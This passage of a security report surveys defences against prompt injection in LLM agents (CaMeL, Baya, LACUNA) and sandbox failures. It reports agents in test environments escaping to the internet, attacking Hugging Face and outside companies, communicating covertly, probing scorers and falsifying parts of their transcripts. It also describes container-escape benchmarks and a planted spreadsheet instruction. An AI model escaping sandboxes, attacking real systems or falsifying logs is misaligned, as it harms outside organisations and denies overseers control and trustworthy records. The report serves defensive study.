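Writing the program first also adds delay, which *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) warns can exceed ten seconds when the quarantined model reads ten emails. In internal tests, reusing known-safe programs and extracting data with ordinary code reduced the delay by up to half.

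### Who writes the policies

CaMeL's developers wrote 28 security policies for the AgentDojo tools that Nikolaou and colleagues examined. A company with its own tools has to write its own policies and decide which sources to trust. Whether to trust a calendar entry, for example, may depend on whether its description came from the user or from a stranger who sent the invitation.

Some tasks require an exception. If a user asks the agent to find a friend's payment details on the friend's website and send $50, untrusted data has to determine where the money goes. Garby and colleagues built an agent, Randori, whose planning model can approve specific exceptions in the program before the agent reads any outside data. With the model Qwen3.7-plus, Randori completed 75% of banking runs when it could make exceptions and 62.5% when it couldn't. The test had only 16 tasks, which is too few for a precise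 comparison.

Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks on Randori succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to make the payment described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Tracking where the data came from can't prevent this, because the user wanted the agent to follow the payment instructions in that file.

The tracking can also have gaps. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL treated an untrusted value as trusted once the program had inserted it into a longer piece of text. They also found a subtler flaw that can leak secrets. If a program changes a variable only when an account balance is low, an unchanged variable reveals that the balance is high. CaMeL labels the variable as secret when the program makes the change but not when it skips it. An attacker who controls only the data would still need the planning model to write such a program. Garby and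 colleagues wrote an interpreter with a computer-checked proof that it prevents this kind of leak.

CaMeL's policies also check only one tool call at a time, so they can't easily express a rule such as "every incident ticket must eventually be resolved or passed on". Nikolaou and colleagues check the whole program for such rules before it runs. This is possible despite Rice's theorem because CaMeL's restricted Python excludes open-ended loops and the checker rejects some safe programs. The checker could fully reproduce 22 of the 28 security policies. Some of the others depend on facts available only during the run, such as who can open a shared file.

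### Six design patterns

CaMeL is one example of a broader approach. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) describe six patterns based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any harmful action. They doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current language models, so each pattern limits what the agent can do.

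| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Very little, but the agent can do only what is on the list |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes the list of tool calls before reading any data | Change the inputs to those calls, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate copy of the model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get the wrong answer for the attacker's own document |
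| Dual LLM | A model with tools handles untrusted values only as placeholders, which a model without tools fills in | Change the values |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a full program that calls tools and quarantined models | Change the values |
| Context minimisation | The agent deletes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Affect the steps before the deletion |

CaMeL uses the code-then-execute pattern and adds labels and policies to protect the values. Context minimisation mainly targets harmful text in the user's own message, which the other patterns mostly don't address.

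The code-then-execute pattern suits the analyst's original chart request quite well. If the analyst names the columns to plot, the model can write the charting script without opening the spreadsheet, so no model reads the planted cell. But the model then can't notice that a column is blank or that last quarter's figures are in a different currency. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe the same loss for a database agent, which can no longer check whether the query results answer the question.

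### Compile-then-execute for web agents

An ordinary web agent looks at a page, chooses a click and looks again, so it learns what a site can do as it goes. An agent that writes its program in advance needs that information at the start. Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, therefore prepared a documented list of operations for each site by hand. Where a site had no programming interface for an action, such as voting on a forum post, they wrote code that performed it through a browser.

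Their agent, Baya, uses the list to write a Python program and tests it on invented responses in a sandbox with no network access. A separate process then runs the program on the live site. If the program fails, Baya receives an error message stripped of the site's content and can revise the program up to three times.

Chow and colleagues tested Baya on 581 tasks with three models. It completed 77.8% of them on average, compared with 66.7% for an ordinary agent that had the same operations and a browser, and 55.1% for one with only a browser. In a security test with 84 attack scenarios, none of the attacks influenced Baya. They influenced the two ordinary agents in 16.2% and 25.5% of cases, but rarely achieved the attacker's final goal, with a success rate of at most 5.6% for any combination of agent, model and website.

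Security restrictions don't usually increase the number of completed tasks. The ordinary agent with the same operations did worse overall, so those operations can't fully explain the increase. But the tasks suited Baya. An earlier analysis of the benchmark found no task that required the agent to take new instructions from a page. Baya couldn't handle a request to find an email from the boss and do whatever it says. It was also slower and more expensive, averaging 327 seconds and $0.70 per task, compared with 87 seconds and $0.34 for the ordinary agent with the same operations. These figures exclude the work of preparing each site's list.

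An attacker can still influence the outcome within the program's steps, such as by getting Baya to buy a counterfeit product, and Chow and colleagues don't try to prevent this. In practice, planted instructions seldom had the chance to mislead a model, because only 11 of 627 programs used one to interpret the site's content. The rest sorted and filtered it with ordinary code.

### Checking permissions before any code runs

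LACUNA is more flexible because the model can write new code during the run. A developer writes a Scala program with gaps, each with a task and a required result type. When the program reaches a gap, the model writes code to fill it, possibly after reading untrusted text. The Scala compiler then checks all of that code before any of it runs.

If the code refers to a tool that isn't available at that point or returns the wrong type of result, the compiler rejects all of it and the model tries again. Python would typically run the code until it reached the faulty line, so a script might deduct money from an account and then crash. LACUNA would reject the code before running it, leaving the balance unchanged.

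The compiler can check permissions in the same way. Code can use a file or a network connection only through a special value that grants access, and the developer decides which of these values are available in each gap. If the step that reads the supplier's spreadsheet has no network permission, the compiler will reject any code there that tries to connect, even if planted text caused the model to write it.

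This flexibility seems to let a few more attacks through. The table compares LACUNA with CaMeL's published results on AgentDojo and gives the share of tasks completed in each area.

| Design and model | Successful attacks | Banking | Workspace | Slack | Travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 of 949 | 52.8% | 53.8% | 48.6% | 1.4% |
| LACUNA, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7 of 949 | 63.2% | 56.3% | 42.9% | 63.6% |
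| CaMeL, o4-mini | 1 of 949 | 62.5% | 81.4% | 68.6% | 74.3% |
| LACUNA, o4-mini | 1 of 949 | 66.0% | 55.5% | 49.5% | 71.4% |

Neither design is consistently better at completing tasks. LACUNA can't stop an attacker from misusing a permission that the task needs, and the check protects very little if the developer grants too many permissions.

Writing Scala that passes the check is also hard for some models. On a separate customer-service benchmark, DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 76.0% of 392 tasks with LACUNA and 90.0% with ordinary tool calls. Zhao and colleagues call this "on par", but LACUNA's score is 14 percentage points lower.

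### Why a coding agent still needs a sandbox

An agent can't write all its debugging code in advance, because it has to run the tests and read the error before it can decide what to change. Baya can safely learn from its errors because the people who prepared the operations control what the error messages contain, but a failing test can print anything, including text from a file that an attacker wrote.

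A quarantined model can reduce outside material to a strict format. In the safest design that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues could suggest for a software engineering agent, untrusted code and documentation become a bare description of the available functions, with, for example, names of at most 30 characters. The agent then loses the explanations and examples that make documentation useful.

Coding agents also need to start other programs, but neither CaMeL's labels nor LACUNA's compiler can track what those programs do. If one of CaMeL's tools is a shell, the interpreter can check the command and where its text came from, but not which files the command opens. LACUNA has a similar gap, so Zhao and colleagues recommend a "safe mode" that forbids launching outside programs. A coding agent could hardly run a compiler or a test suite in that mode. The operating system's limits, however, do apply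 to outside programs.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues therefore recommend sandboxing for every agent, whichever pattern it uses. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) also calls sandboxed code execution an essential addition to a fixed plan. It advises giving each step only the tools it needs. This matters because an ordinary agent may read untrusted text while carrying out a single step.

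The analyst could combine the two approaches. A program fixed in advance would run the charting script in a sandbox with no network access, then email the chart to an address the analyst had typed. The sandbox would keep a harmful script away from the cloud credentials, and CaMeL's interpreter would check who receives the chart. Neither could replace the other, and the chart might still be wrong even with both in place.

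## Tests and incidents in which sandboxes failed

In 2026, several groups tested agent sandboxes. OpenAI and Anthropic also disclosed that agents had broken into other organisations' systems from test environments that should have had no internet access.

### Comparisons of sandbox products

TNG Technology Consulting's *AI Insight #5* describes a test of four sandboxes in September 2026. TNG, which had built two of the four, put a file of API keys and some user data in an agent's working folder and a set of fake secrets elsewhere on the machine. It then told agents running models such as Claude Opus and Sonnet to escape. The agents tried six kinds of attack: reading the keys, reading outside the working folder, writing or deleting outside it, reaching the internet, sending data out, and running dangerous shell commands. TNG turned off the agents' permission prompts so that only the sandbox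 could stop them.

None of the sandboxes blocked all six, but TNG judged each of them better than no sandbox. Claude Code's built-in sandbox, running on macOS, protected well against unwanted writes and attempts to gain extra privileges, but it left reading and network access open, and the agent sent the whole file of keys to an outside server. Claude Code normally asks before a command contacts a new site, so turning off the prompts may partly explain the leak. Nono, an open-source tool that uses Landlock or Seatbelt, couldn't block a single file inside a permitted folder on Linux, and its network limits took careful configuration.

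TNG's own sandboxes did better. OMAC, which encloses the whole agent, blocked access to the keys, blocked reads and writes outside the folder, and sent network traffic through a proxy. TNG's Docker container also protected the keys, the host's files and the network. The agent had administrator rights inside the container and wiped the container's files, but it did not harm the host.

OMAC builds its rules from the user's answers to prompts about files and hosts, so its protection depends on how careful those answers are. TNG doesn't name an attack that got past OMAC or say how many times it ran each test. The results are useful for finding gaps, but they can't show how often an agent would exploit them.

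In November, *Sandboxing AI Coding Agents* (Amiet, 2026) compared Nono with Docker Sandboxes, Microsandbox and OpenShell, none of which TNG had tested. In *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) examined Microsandbox and four other products on one Linux server, using each product's default settings. They measured six properties, including how much of the host's kernel each sandbox uses and how quickly each product adopts security fixes. They didn't try to break out with unpublished flaws.

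Products with the same type of isolation could differ a lot. E2B and Microsandbox both use microVMs, but the host lets E2B's monitor make only 55 different system calls, while Microsandbox's monitor has no such filter. The speed of updates varied even more. The makers of the underlying isolation software typically had a fix ready when a flaw became public, but some products took much longer to adopt new versions, so a company that chose a microVM for its strong isolation could still be running software with known flaws. E2B's default version for customers who run it themselves hadn't changed in 399 days, and the longest measured delay was at least 471 days.

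Andronchik and Lokhmakov don't rank the products overall. They also warn against treating a lack of published vulnerabilities as proof of safety. The software behind Microsandbox had none, but its developers didn't test it continuously with random inputs, and there were no academic studies of it.

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) reports a test of one real sandbox with 94 harmful commands. In 28 cases the result revealed little about the sandbox, for example because the agent refused or the command couldn't run. Of the other 66 commands, the sandbox's tools or approval step blocked 61, and five took effect. Three of those five deleted files inside the workspace, and one result was unclear because the agent had created extra files.

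The fifth command deleted a decoy file outside the workspace, on a different drive. The system reported success and gave no error message, so a user would have had no sign that the limit had failed. One escape in 66 attempts is too few to estimate a failure rate reliably.

### Escapes from deliberately weakened containers

*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models can break out of vulnerable containers. The team, from the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), built 18 tasks around documented flaws and mistakes. In each task, a model had shell access inside a container and had to read a secret file outside it. The container ran in a virtual machine, so a model that escaped was still confined. Each model made five attempts at each task.

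The large models had high success rates on the easiest tasks, which involved wrong settings, such as giving a container far more privileges than it needed. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each succeeded in 40% of attempts at the middle level of difficulty and in none at the two hardest levels. Many attempts cost about $1. Across all tasks, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points.

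These results were out of date within two months. Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, solved every task at least once. In each of its 14 failed runs, the sandbox had crashed while the model was attacking it. Part of the improvement may have come from a higher token limit of 100 million per attempt, 40 times the original.

Models also found four escape routes that the team hadn't planned. Two of these routes used default login details left in the virtual machine layer, a basic configuration mistake by specialists who were building the sandbox to study escapes.

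The benchmark measures what a model can do when a weakness exists, but not how common such weaknesses are. Nobody monitored the containers, the models were given escape as their goal, and no task required breaking out of a virtual machine. Marchand and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't rely on plain Docker alone. They cite advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre to use at least a virtual machine, with further container isolation inside it.

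### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a sandbox failure with real victims. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents attack a piece of software to retrieve a secret. The sandboxes had no direct internet access, but the agents could install software through Artifactory, an internal OpenAI service that could go online to fetch packages. The agents found previously unknown flaws in Artifactory and used the service to reach the internet.

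The agents also used Artifactory to communicate, although OpenAI had meant them to work separately. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, this required only the minimal permissions needed to install packages. METR found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

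The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging system. They then attacked OpenAI's own network and gained full control of a research cluster. OpenAI says the events didn't affect its customers' data or its products.

METR concluded that the attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to learn how the benchmark scored answers. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. They had worked out how to produce the secrets anyway, but they assumed that the scorer would check how they got them. OpenAI's version of the scorer had no such check, so the attack didn't improve the agents' scores.

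OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. After an outage in July, the security team rebuilt Artifactory, which erased the messages, but the people leading the response didn't know the agents had been communicating. By 8 July, agents were reaching the internet again. OpenAI discovered their activity only after an alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly reported an intrusion.

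OpenAI had a system for monitoring models' written reasoning, but it wasn't running on these evaluations. The company estimates that the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI is also redesigning its network so that compromising one service isn't enough to give agents access to the internet. This matters because agents could reach Artifactory from inside the sandbox and Artifactory could reach the internet, which made its flaws as serious as flaws in the sandbox itself.

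METR's investigation provides some independent support for OpenAI's account. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts but relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them, and METR acknowledges that these agents were often unreliable. The investigation covered only events up to 13 July, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says it noted any important removals.

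In about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, an agent had falsified small parts by disguising one command as another. Airlock keeps its log outside the agent's virtual machine partly because of this kind of tampering.

### The open connection in Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. The models didn't need to break out of a sandbox, because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the test machines connected to the open internet. Claude had been told in its prompts that it had no internet access.

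In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target and reached a database containing several hundred rows of production data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran in the hour or so it was online. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. In the third, an internal research model broke into a company's application but stopped after concluding that the target was real.

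Anthropic initially reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs but missed some that had internet access. In August, Anthropic learned that an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.6 had also broken into outside systems in January, which brought the total to four incidents. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents of similar severity.

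Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July, it described them as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model's alignment, because Claude, in its written reasoning, treated the real systems as part of the exercise. By September, it had concluded that the models tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real and took reckless actions to complete the task. When Anthropic re-ran parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous.

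One of Anthropic's new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it also accepted the model's reasoning that the systems were simulated. Auto mode's classifier, which doesn't read the agent's explanations, would have blocked two of the three incidents from July's report.

Anthropic believes that isolating the machines as intended would have prevented all four incidents. A limit on the network would have worked regardless of what the models concluded about their surroundings, but someone has to confirm that the limit is in place. *AI Sandboxes* (2026), which proposes ways to measure sandboxes, argues that a claim of containment requires a record that the relevant control was active during the run. Anthropic's prompt stated only what the company believed about the network. Trying to connect from each test machine before the models started work would have revealed the mistake.

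### Four kinds of failure

The published failures have four kinds of causes: a flaw in the isolation software, a wrong setting, misuse of a permitted path, and a part of the agent left outside the sandbox.

OpenAI's incident began with flaws in the software meant to control the agents' access to packages. An older example is Leaky Vessels, a flaw in runc, a program that many container systems use to start containers. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reports that the flaw let a specially made container reach the host's files. Updates fix such flaws once someone reports them, but only a second barrier helps against unknown flaws.

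Wrong settings caused Anthropic's four incidents and explain why the easiest tasks in Marchand and colleagues' benchmark were easy. Default settings can also be wrong. *ClawsBench* (2026), a test of agents doing office work, describes a command checker in Google's Gemini CLI that allows every action if it is turned off or fails to start. Claude Code has a similar weakness because, by default, it runs commands without a sandbox if the sandbox can't start.

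A sandbox can enforce its rules correctly while an agent misuses what they permit, as in the Cowork file upload. *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems* (2026) describes another case, in which the sandbox allowed Codex to write settings files that would make a package installer download software from an attacker's server. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions the AISI test in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online after AISI had deliberately given it internet access.

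The trust-prompt flaws in Claude Code affected parts of the agent that its sandbox did not cover. Gemini CLI had a related problem when it ran unattended, because a malicious project's settings could approve shell commands in advance.

One incident can involve more than one kind of failure. OpenAI's agents needed software flaws to reach the internet, but they set up their message board with the permissions OpenAI had given them for installing packages.

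Wrong settings are probably the best documented kind of sandbox failure, because the evidence comes from both real incidents and controlled tests. OpenAI and METR have published more about the Hugging Face incident than is available about most other cases, but it is a single incident. The evidence on misused paths and on parts left outside the sandbox comes largely from researchers' demonstrations, which show that an attack is possible but not whether anyone has used it against ordinary users.

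The published cases aren't a random sample, so counting them wouldn't show which kind of failure is most common. Researchers test popular products and report attacks that work. Companies decide what to search for and what to publish, and Anthropic began its search only because OpenAI had disclosed an incident. Data that leaves through a permitted address may not trigger an alarm, so this kind of failure could be much more common than the published cases suggest.

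Rashidi reviewed 39 papers on the security of running agents' code and found that researchers almost never compare isolation with detailed access rules on the same benchmark. A developer choosing between a stronger virtual machine and narrower permissions therefore has little direct evidence about which would prevent more harm.

### Whether the incidents apply to ordinary agents

The agents in the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents were doing security tasks that required them to attack something. Both companies had also left out safeguards they use in their products, to measure what the models could do. An agent charting sales figures has no need to attack anything and usually runs with more safeguards.

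The design of OpenAI's test made the incident worse. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents most responsible for the incident also used unusually large amounts of reasoning. OpenAI later repeated ExploitGym evaluations with ChatGPT's standard instructions and agent program, and found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold. Anthropic likewise considers the behaviour in its incidents unlikely in ordinary use.

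*ClawsBench* recorded no successful sandbox bypass in 7,224 trials of office work. If those trials were independent and typical of such work, the true bypass rate would probably be below about 0.04%. But this doesn't show that the sandbox would withstand a determined attack, because an agent organising email has little reason to attack its sandbox.

An attacker can supply that reason, for example by using the planted cell in the analyst's spreadsheet to instruct the agent to look for a way out instead of reading the credentials file. A model that is good at finding flaws would be more dangerous if it complied. This is the best argument for treating escape as a growing concern for everyone who uses agents. The results for Mythos Preview suggest that the skill needed to escape is becoming easier to acquire and more common. OpenAI calls its incident a "warning shot" and expects many other models,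 including open-source ones, to reach similar capabilities soon.

An internal research model led the attack in OpenAI's incident, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which people can use in Codex, reproduced one of the exploits and copied private evaluation data into a public dataset.

More capable models won't necessarily try to escape more often. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. However, the newer models did so only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so the test may not predict what they would do on real systems. Anthropic's pre-release tests had also failed to reveal how serious the problem was in Mythos 5.

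Because a model's behaviour is hard to predict, Abdollahi and colleagues assume that the agent may be malicious from the start. This assumption seems excessive for an agent that draws charts in a disposable container with no credentials or network access, where an escape is unlikely and there is little to steal. It makes more sense for an agent that runs for days, has access to production systems or shares a server with other customers' agents.

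Coding agents can also be attacked during ordinary use. In 2026, the hacking contest Pwn2Own Berlin added a category for coding agents, with Claude Code, Codex and Cursor as targets. According to Rashidi, an entry had to cross a security boundary during a common use of the agent, such as working with a repository that the contestant controlled. Tricking the model into saying something didn't count, nor did attacks that required an unsafe mode. Contestants demonstrated flaws in all three agents, although several attempts against Claude Code and Codex used flaws the companies already knew about.
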